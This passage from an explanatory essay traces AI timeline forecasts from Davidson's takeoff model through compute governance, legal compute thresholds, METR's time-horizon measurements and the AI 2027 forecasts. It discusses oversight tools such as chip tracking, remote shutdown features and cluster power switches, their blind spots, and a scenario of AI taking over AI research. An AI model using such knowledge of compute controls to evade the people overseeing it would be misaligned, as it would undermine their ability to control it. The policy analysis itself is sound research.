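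Both models also leave out new tasks that emerge over time. Davidson's weights come from 2020 wages, so they don't include a job that appears in 2030. GATE's list of tasks is fixed, so the model can't show people finding new work as AI takes over the old, as is commonly argued. New tasks matter less if AI can learn them too, as both models assume it eventually will, but they could make the middle of takeoff look very different.

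Davidson thought the practical difficulty of automating only part of a job supported a faster takeoff. He cited research finding that most occupations include some tasks suited to machine learning, but that few occupations can be fully automated and using AI in the others usually means redesigning the job. If a company must rebuild its work around a system that can do only a fifth of it, partial automation may not be worthwhile until AI can do nearly everything, and the 20% mark would then come only shortly before the 100% mark.

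AI took decades to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players in chess, Go and draughts, which Davidson considered an important argument for a slow takeoff. One possible reply is that employers pay professionals, not beginners, and AI crossed the range of professional skill much faster. Investment in game-playing programs also grew more slowly than he expected for AI in general, and the programs did not help to improve themselves.

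### The fixed requirement

Davidson's framework, like Cotra's, assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. Yudkowsky rejected this assumption in 2021. Neither Davidson nor GATE provides new evidence for the compute requirement, but both show what follows if it is roughly right.

Erdil and colleagues described several ways in which a single measure of effective compute could mislead. A new method might reduce the compute needed for existing abilities without adding new ones, or make a new kind of task possible while saving little compute on old ones. Some training steps must also happen in sequence, so adding chips cannot speed them up. They cited an estimate that moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. To reach an effective 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP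 with a physical run of 10³¹, developers would need algorithms about 300,000 times as efficient.

Neither model accounts for training data. A developer with enough compute might still lack examples of the work it wants AI to do, especially if collecting them requires physical experiments. This could delay automation, but Davidson noted that takeoff could also be faster if data were the main obstacle and someone found a quick way to produce it.

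Erdil and colleagues defended effective compute as a useful simplification, because few other factors predict AI progress as well. That supports using it to forecast which AI systems will perform better. It gives less support to a precise threshold for automating the whole economy, because that threshold is ten or more orders of magnitude above any training run completed by the time either model came out.

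### Acceleration through software

Takeoff, as Davidson defined it, ends with AGI. He expected that less than a year later, AI would be far better than people at virtually every cognitive task, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Human researchers were already doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms roughly once a year. AGI would increase the research effort more than tenfold, so he estimated that the next doubling would take a month or less.

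He thought this would more likely than not lead to a "software-only singularity", in which better algorithms speed up the research that produces still better algorithms, without any need for more chips. If each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, however, progress slows even as AI researchers become more capable.

Computing power for experiments could also limit AI progress. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so a million AI researchers may achieve little more than a thousand if they are all waiting for the same chips. Davidson included this limit in his model by giving experiments the role that machines and equipment play in the wider economy. He accepted that experiments or months-long training runs might prevent a singularity, but still expected the step beyond AGI to take less than a year.

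Davidson's argument works best if AGI takes a lot of compute to train. He estimated that running one AGI would take about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms. At that rate, the compute for a 10³⁶ FLOP training run could run about 3 trillion AGIs for a year, far more than the tens of thousands of people who were developing software for the most advanced AI. If 10²⁸ FLOP were enough to train AGI and each copy needed the same compute to run, the training compute could run only about 32,000 AGIs for a year. Davidson therefore made an exception for training requirements below 10²⁸ FLOP, because there might not be enough compute to run the AGIs needed to speed up research significantly.

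## From compute forecasts to rules on compute, 2021–2026

Cotra, Davidson and the researchers who built GATE all treated training compute as a main cause of AI's abilities. Policy researchers started from the same premise and argued that if the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, and that compute sits in a few large buildings full of countable chips, a government can find out who is training such models and set conditions. This approach, called compute governance, requires a weaker assumption than a timeline forecast does. Cotra had to estimate how much compute transformative AI needs, while a regulator only has to believe that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable than others of their time.

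### Heim's work in 2021

Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer who later co-founded Epoch AI, is the clearest documented link between compute forecasts and rules on compute. During a 2021 fellowship with Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, he spent about 300 hours on a series of posts, *Transformative AI and Compute*. In the second post, he broke down Cotra's model to show where compute enters it. He called her report the most detailed work on AI timelines he knew of and adopted her division of affordable compute into price, spending and algorithmic progress.

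Heim spent most of that post on hardware, the part of the forecast that Cotra trusted least. She had sketched how a dollar might buy about 144 times as much compute after roughly 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Three more factors of 2 would come from spreading research costs over more years, from lower sale prices, and from economies of scale combined with further specialisation. Heim inferred from this that if chip designs stopped improving, manufacturers could make the same designs more cheaply. That partly answers Nostalgebraist's objection that the whole forecast depended on Moore's law.

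In the third post of *Transformative AI and Compute*, Heim turned to governance. He credited Markus Anderljung and Alexis Carlier, who had argued in a 2021 list of research ideas that compute might be easier to govern than talent, ideas or data because it takes up physical space, uses a lot of energy and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Heim added that people working on AI governance seemed to agree more about compute than about most other goals, since they wanted to restrict less cautious developers' access to it. He thought it fairly likely that governments would tighten export rules on AI hardware within decades, and might even legally classify it as a weapon.

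Bio Anchors therefore shaped the forecasting half of Heim's series, but the argument for regulating compute came from other sources. Heim also put compute governance and compute-based forecasting under separate headings in *Transformative AI and Compute reading list*.

### Older roots

Researchers had pointed out that compute is easy to measure at least two years before Cotra's draft. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI showed how quickly the largest training runs were growing, and noted that compute was much easier to quantify than data or new algorithms. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tim Hwang complained that policy documents, such as a 2016 White House report, mentioned computing power only in passing as one cause of recent breakthroughs. He argued that hardware also influences how AI affects society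 and the economy.

Open Philanthropy was also funding AI policy research before the report. In 2019 it gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that later studied the chip supply chain. Heim relied on that research for his account of AI chips, and one of his two mentors worked at CSET.

The US government has made the most forceful use of compute as a policy tool so far. On 7 October 2022 it banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted exports of the machines and software needed to make them. It aimed to slow the technological progress of geopolitical rivals, especially their militaries, and that aim doesn't depend on whether transformative AI arrives in 2040 or 2060.

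Without Bio Anchors, the export controls and the basic argument for governing compute would almost certainly still have existed. It is harder to say how many people would have worked on compute governance. Heim might have reached the subject by another route, but Cotra's model was part of what he studied when deciding whether to specialise in it. He then joined Sevilla's group, whose founders acknowledged a debt to her.

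### Ideas from Open Philanthropy's staff

In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, published 12 tentative ideas for US policy. Two years earlier he had written that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the outcome of transformative AI. Several of his new ideas relied on compute:

- control exports of models trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example as much as $1 billion could buy at the time
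- track the most advanced chips, and require a licence to bring large numbers of them together
- require security features on those chips, which could let officials check compliance or shut chips down remotely
- give large computing clusters a power switch that works without a network

Muehlhauser stressed that these were his own opinions and that none of the ideas was original to him. He also wrote that they rested on a strategic picture like the one in Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series. Bio Anchors was Karnofsky's main evidence that the technology would arrive this century, so Cotra's forecast indirectly supported the case for acting, though it did not determine which actions Muehlhauser proposed.

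His $1 billion example is weak evidence of a closer link. Cotra had assumed the same budget for the largest training run of 2025, but $1 billion is an obvious round number, and he did not cite her for it.

The economist Tyler Cowen thought some of the ideas were acceptable if officials applied them liberally, but he strongly opposed the security features, which he feared would lead to complete surveillance of computing and drive a lot of activity underground.

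### Why chips are easier to govern than software

The fullest statement of the case came in February 2024 from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The 19 co-authors included staff of OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim then worked. They compared compute with the other inputs to AI and found four properties that make it easier to govern:

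- **Detectable.** A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts of power before cooling. Only about 140 data centres in the world were in the size class of the one that probably trained GPT-4.
- **Excludable.** Two people can use the same algorithm at once, but not the same chip. The owner of a chip can disconnect a user, while nobody can recall a published paper.
- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. No comparable measure exists for a researcher's talent.
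- **Made by few suppliers.** One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML produces, and Nvidia designs more than 90% of the graphics processors in data centres.

Sastry and colleagues also argued that governments should not wait until models are finished and regulate only how people use them. Running one copy of a model takes little compute, so once someone had leaked or stolen a model, officials could not find every copy. Training is the last stage at which a dangerous model is hard to hide. They acknowledged that a government could put a data centre underground, and that satellite images can't distinguish AI training from ordinary cloud computing. Closer monitoring could also expose private data and trade secrets, or concentrate power in whoever controls the chips.

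The paper's main argument does not require a date for transformative AI. The paper cites Cotra's 2020 report, alongside work by Davidson and by Barnett and Besiroglu, as an example of forecasting that governments could use to anticipate which abilities and developers would matter in coming years. This is one optional use of compute data, and the main argument does not depend on it. The paper draws more heavily on Epoch AI's dataset, its source for the finding that training compute had grown 350 million-fold in 13 years.

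Forecasts do matter for how long rules on compute can work. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in their introduction to the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, gave the approach only a decade or two before better algorithms let people train dangerous models on a home computer. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A good home graphics card that sustains 5 × 10¹³ FLOP a second performs about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 63,000 times larger, a gap of 16 doublings. If algorithms halve the requirement every two years and the price of compute halves every two and a half, as Cotra assumed for her medium-horizon anchor, the gap closes in about 18 years. If algorithms instead halve the requirement every nine months, it closes in about nine years. Faster progress therefore brings transformative AI closer in Cotra's model and shortens the period in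 which governments can control it through chips.

Heim was less worried about that moment than his interviewer was. He expected that by then large companies and governments would have far better models, which they could use for defence. He also pointed out that in 2023 fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were using more than 1,000 advanced chips for months at a time. A regulator could begin with those organisations, or with the few cloud companies that rented them the chips.

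### How lawmakers chose the numbers

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a developer. Lawmakers have used two main values.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | report training plans and safety-test results to the government | revoked January 2025 |
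| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect it from theft | in force |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ operations and a cost of at least $100 million | safety testing and safeguards | vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | publish safety plans, report serious incidents | in force |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | similar to California's | takes effect January 2027 |

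According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article from the Institute for Law & AI, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Joe Biden's order was about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, and no known model exceeded it. The order also required reports on any computing cluster able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that rate could train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold in about 12 days, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of that speed.

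California State Senator Scott Wiener gave a similar reason for using 10²⁶ in SB 1047. He explained in KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, a 2024 Associated Press story, that the number excluded models that developers had already tested and that could not cause critical harm. Both he and the Biden administration treated the number as temporary.

The EU instead set its threshold at the level of existing models. The December 2023 deal on the AI Act introduced a category for systemic risk. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the talks that led to it as some of the most contentious and heavily lobbied on the law. Under the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a general-purpose model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Office can also add a model trained with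 less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to one press report, *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission suggested that negotiators had picked the number to capture the leading models of that time. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) immediately called it too high, because to his knowledge only GPT-4, possibly Gemini, and one or two others exceeded it.

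These explanations all compare the threshold with existing models, and none mentions a forecast of transformative AI. The numbers also make a direct link to Bio Anchors unlikely. Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, her lowest, is 100 times the US threshold, and her median for the medium-horizon anchor is 300 million times the threshold. Three years of algorithmic progress at her rates would have narrowed those gaps by less than a factor of three. The threshold of 10²⁶ also falls in the range where she had deliberately reduced the probability that a model would be transformative, so someone using her distribution to judge danger would have had little reason to choose it.

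Any influence was more likely indirect, through the Epoch AI database that Heim considered invaluable to policymakers. But policymakers needed its record of past training runs, which does not depend on Cotra's framework.

### Checking a model against a threshold

A regulator or outside researcher can estimate a model's training compute from its number of parameters and the amount of training data. For each token of data, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

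6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Chip time gives a second estimate. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours on H100s, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that speed, the total was about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than 20% above the first estimate.

Llama 3.1 405B was therefore well above the EU threshold and well below the American one. An error of a factor of two, the margin that Sevilla and colleagues allowed for such estimates, would not move it across either threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, although the model was competitive with some of the best of its time.

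### The case against thresholds

Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. KSL quotes her as calling thresholds as governments had written them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her argument applies mainly to fixed thresholds, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that this requirement halves every nine months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would need only 10²⁵ by April 2026. The ability that worried the Biden administration could then appear in a model far below the administration's threshold.

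Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. The same article reports that many such techniques improve performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than 20-fold increase. With a 20-fold gain, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶. The EU counts compute from fine-tuning towards its threshold, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much compute as the main run, so the model would still be below the threshold. Developers can also train a smaller model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, to get similar abilities with much less compute.

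Inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it, poses a deeper problem for training compute thresholds. A model can perform better by reasoning longer before it answers, or by trying a question many times and keeping the best attempt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites a case in which performance kept improving as inference compute grew 10,000-fold. But GPT-4 probably could not have made good use of 100,000 times as much inference compute without further research. A regulator could try to add inference to the threshold, but the total would then depend on how each customer used the model, which nobody knows when training ends. One possible fix is a second, lower training threshold for systems that use a lot of inference.

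Some dangerous models need little compute of any kind. Researchers modified MegaSyn, a drug-design program, to look for toxic molecules, and it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The lower US threshold for biological models was an attempt to address such cases, but it covered only models trained mainly on biological sequences.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Regulators might not have the staff to examine them all, and many would be unremarkable by then.

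### Heim and Koessler's defence

Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They defended the threshold as a first filter for picking out models that deserve closer examination, not for deciding whether a model is dangerous. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. The threshold also exempts universities and small companies without any need to examine them. Heim and Koessler thought capability tests should supplement the threshold, and that it was a mistake to ask which was better.

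Their defence answers Hooker well where a law only requires developers to report and test models above the compute threshold. It would be much weaker for a law that banned every model above the threshold and allowed every model below it. But even a threshold used only as a filter has to catch the right models, and the objections about algorithms and inference suggest that it will miss more of them over time.

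Updating the threshold is hard because the laws use one number for two aims, which can require moving it in opposite directions. If lawmakers are worried about unknown abilities in the newest models, they should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. But they should lower it to keep covering a particular ability, such as help with building a biological weapon, as training a model with that ability takes less compute.

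Heim and Koessler considered effective compute, the central quantity in Cotra's model, a highly promising alternative. It would correct for better algorithms automatically. Forecasters can work with a range of estimates for it, but it is too uncertain to be a clear legal test because companies need to know whether the law applies to them. Under Ho and colleagues' range for algorithmic progress, after three years a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could count as anything from about 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute.

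### The law in late 2026

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The revocation removed the basis for a detailed reporting rule that the Commerce Department had proposed. Export rules known as the AI Diffusion Framework set a separate federal threshold of 10²⁶, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

The EU has gone further. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, published in August 2026, reported that since that month the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's success had led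 EU policymakers to consider changing the 10²⁵ threshold, but it has not changed.

The Commission has already raised a lower threshold, which it uses to help decide which models count as general-purpose. It proposed 10²² FLOP in a draft and used 10²³ in its guidelines of July 2025, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge noted. Critics still doubt the measure itself. CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, warned in *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) that training compute could quickly become a poor proxy for risk. The law journal article *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) accepted that developers need a clear threshold but questioned whether FLOP should define it.

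State laws in the United States have kept the revoked order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which still uses the threshold to define a frontier model but now counts the operations used to fine-tune it. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

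## The turn to task-length and benchmark trends, 2023–2026

Lawmakers continued to use training compute to identify powerful models, but from 2023 forecasters relied on it less. They tested what AI systems could do and extrapolated from the results, a method Karnofsky had considered unreliable in 2021. He argued that AI does not progress as people do. Programs beat the best chess players long before any could reliably tell a cat from a dog, and he thought AI might show few signs of scientific ability until it was very close to having it. Cotra's report included a hypothetical graph of "AI impressiveness" rising towards TAI, but Karnofsky doubted that experts would ever agree on what to measure on the vertical axis.

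He preferred to track underlying causes, such as the size and cost of models, much as a thermometer shows that water is close to boiling before bubbles appear. He mentioned that AI might learn to do anything a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on, but he thought this progression could be confusing to forecast from. Four years later, a graph of a very similar progression became the best-known chart in AI forecasting.

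### Agents and the call for better tests

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and developers soon connected it to web browsers and command lines to build agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps. Cotra had relied on the brain as a guide because nothing in 2020 resembled a transformative model closely enough to test. These agents were crude, but researchers could give them real work and see how much of it they could complete.

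In late 2023 Cotra led an Open Philanthropy call for proposals for standard tests (benchmarks) of how well AI agents perform important real-world tasks. Some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at almost everything within 5 to 20 years, while others expected modest effects. Existing benchmarks could not settle the dispute, because most of them scored answers to self-contained questions. Sceptical and worried experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament had even made the same predictions for such benchmarks.

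*Open Phil releases RFPs on LLM benchmarks and forecasting* announced a call for proposals to build benchmarks for LLM agents, together with a broader call for research on what language models would soon be able to do. For the benchmarks, Open Philanthropy wanted tasks from real professions, with scores that would rise gradually as agents improved. The hardest tasks were to take a human expert at least a few hours, and applicants could create easier ones by choosing work that takes people less time. By July 2024 the benchmark call had led to $25 million in grants.

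Better tests can also help developers build better agents. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objected to a grant of $1,045,620 for a software-engineering benchmark at Princeton, because the professor leading the project was also developing agents. Open Philanthropy had considered this risk in general and judged that the benefits outweighed it.

The call named a set of tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, as an example of what it might fund. METR was therefore already working on such tests, so the call is not evidence that Cotra gave it the idea. She later joined METR, which she described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, as trying to be "the world's early warning system for intelligence explosion". METR had published its main study before she joined, so her move shows a change in her own work but does not explain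 the origin of METR's method.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. They used 170 tasks:

- 66 single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password
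- 97 tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity
- 7 problems in machine-learning research, each set at eight hours

To find out how long the tasks take people, METR timed more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve to its results:

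Probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. The formula therefore gives a 50% chance of success when a task is as long as the model's horizon.

OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, the task length at which it succeeded 50% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter. If it was five times shorter for o3, the model succeeded on 80% of tasks lasting 22 minutes and, because the curve relating success to the logarithm of task length is symmetrical, on 20% of tasks lasting about nine hours.

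A horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the AI works. It also averages very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend, and one extrapolation

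GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019. From then until o3, the best models' horizons doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to one month of human work (167 hours). They took this milestone from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had argued in 2023 that an AI able to outperform most experts who had a month for each task could write large programs, found companies and make scientific discoveries.

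Starting from o3, the calculation is short:

1. A horizon of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, or 91 times o3's 110 minutes.
2. Growing 91-fold takes about 6.5 doublings.
3. At 207 days each, these take 1,350 days, or 3.7 years, which gives a date around the end of 2028.

Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029, because o3 was above the long-run trend line. They suspected that progress had sped up in 2024. If task length doubled every four months, the same calculation would give mid-2027.

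The date depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting point. It would be delayed by one doubling, or seven months, if o3's true horizon were half as long, but by 3.7 years if horizons grew half as fast. Forecasters could therefore disagree about how to time the tasks and still get similar dates, as long as they agreed about the trend.

### Faster growth and harder measurement

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
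|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra and other recent models | reported November 2026 | about a working week |

In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside analysis of the new results, estimated growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with 3.3-fold under the seven-month trend. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) made up a large share of compute spending.

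In January 2026, Cotra expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. The horizon reported in November, one working week, is at the top of her original range and well below her revised guess, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

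She also explained that the newest measurements were so imprecise because METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If o3's successors had kept to the seven-month trend, they would have reached only about 13 hours by then. At the faster rate, horizons would grow from a 40-hour week to the 167-hour month in a little over seven months, reaching it in mid-2027.

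Outside statisticians have found the growth rate more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people's times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that would shift a forecast by about four months.

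A deeper problem is that the same proportional increase in human time may not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed steadily. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fast growth in horizons may partly reflect models passing through a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

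### Time horizon and horizon length

METR's time horizon sounds like Cotra's horizon length, and it is tempting to assume that one came from the other. They are different quantities:

| | Cotra's horizon length | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | the experience a model needs in training before it can tell whether an attempt went well | the length of task that a finished model completes |
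| Unit | the model's subjective time | human working time |
| Where the number comes from | the forecaster's judgement | tests |
| Effect of a larger number | training costs more, so TAI comes later | AI is more capable, so TAI looks closer |

A model can have both a short horizon length and a long time horizon. For example, a language model that learns from feedback after every token can still complete a task that takes a person several minutes. Cotra's short-horizon anchor allowed for this.

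Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with proposing that researchers describe AI's abilities by how long tasks take humans. They cite Cotra and Carlsmith for "similar concepts" and mention horizon length in their discussion of earlier work. Cotra reviewed a draft, and Karnofsky gave substantial comments. METR's researchers therefore knew Bio Anchors and saw a connection to their own work, but they took no numbers or formulas from it, and the evidence does not show that their work derives from Cotra's model.

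### AI 2027 and its critics

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Its timelines forecast, led by Eli Lifland, extended METR's trend until AI could do all the coding work of a leading AI company. One version assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before.

If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. When the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and the infinite series adds up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. This sum doesn't depend on the current horizon, so a forecast with the same initial doubling time but a starting horizon of one second instead of one hour would still reach infinity after 45 months.

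The pseudonymous physicist titotal made this a central point of a long critique in June 2025. Changing the starting horizon by enormous factors barely moved the forecast, which suggested that the shape of the curve, rather than METR's data, was determining the date. Titotal thought the forecasters had given too little reason for choosing that shape, and found that a widely shared graph did not match the curve in their model. Titotal accepted that people could make rough models, but thought they should not treat them as rigorous research or base major decisions on them.

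Lifland and his co-authors accepted some of the corrections and revised the forecast, but defended the assumption that growth speeds up. Kwa and colleagues had similarly argued that an AI that can do everything human experts can, however long the task, has an infinite time horizon, so the trend must eventually rise faster than any exponential. This argument supports a steeper curve at some point before AGI, but does not establish when the curve steepens or by how much. On decisions, Lifland and his co-authors replied that people who ignore a forecast still act on some assumption about dates, which is true but does not justify trusting a particular model.

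In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability. A reader replied that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* had put the task length at that reliability at four hours by the end of the year, and considered the gap strong evidence against the curve. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in its scenario.

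### What the AI Futures Model keeps from compute forecasts

The project's next forecasting tool, the AI Futures Model, appeared around the end of 2025. It predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the original version used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute an Automated Coder requires. It then projected when developers would reach that amount, taking into account that research speeds up as AI improves.

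This still compares a compute requirement with the compute developers will have, as Bio Anchors did. But the requirement now comes from measurements of current models rather than from the brain, and research feeds back into growth, as in Davidson's framework. Kokotajlo knew the structure of Bio Anchors well from his earlier debates with Cotra. But effective compute was common in forecasting by then, so the resemblance alone cannot show which earlier model he and his colleagues followed.

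The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts often. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder at mid-2028 instead of late 2029, after the project shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4–4.5 months. By August, Lifland and colleagues were saying they were dissatisfied with time horizons. They did not know what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate.

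They therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Uplift alone also gives a simple forecast. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the model extrapolates the excess above 1. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

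The full forecasts, which combined all three methods with each author's judgement, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. But the forecasters shared a model and nearly all their data, and Lifland's range still covered more than 40 years.

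### The capability index and the November forecasts

Another way to follow progress is to combine many tests into one score. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, introduced in 2025, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

Expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the results of many models on many benchmarks. Researchers can therefore compare two models tested on different benchmarks by using other models tested on both. The scale can also continue after models get nearly everything right on an older benchmark. But unlike a time horizon, a point on the index has no meaning in human terms, and nobody knows what score a transformative AI would have.

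The index soon became important to timeline forecasts. In early November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and then, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

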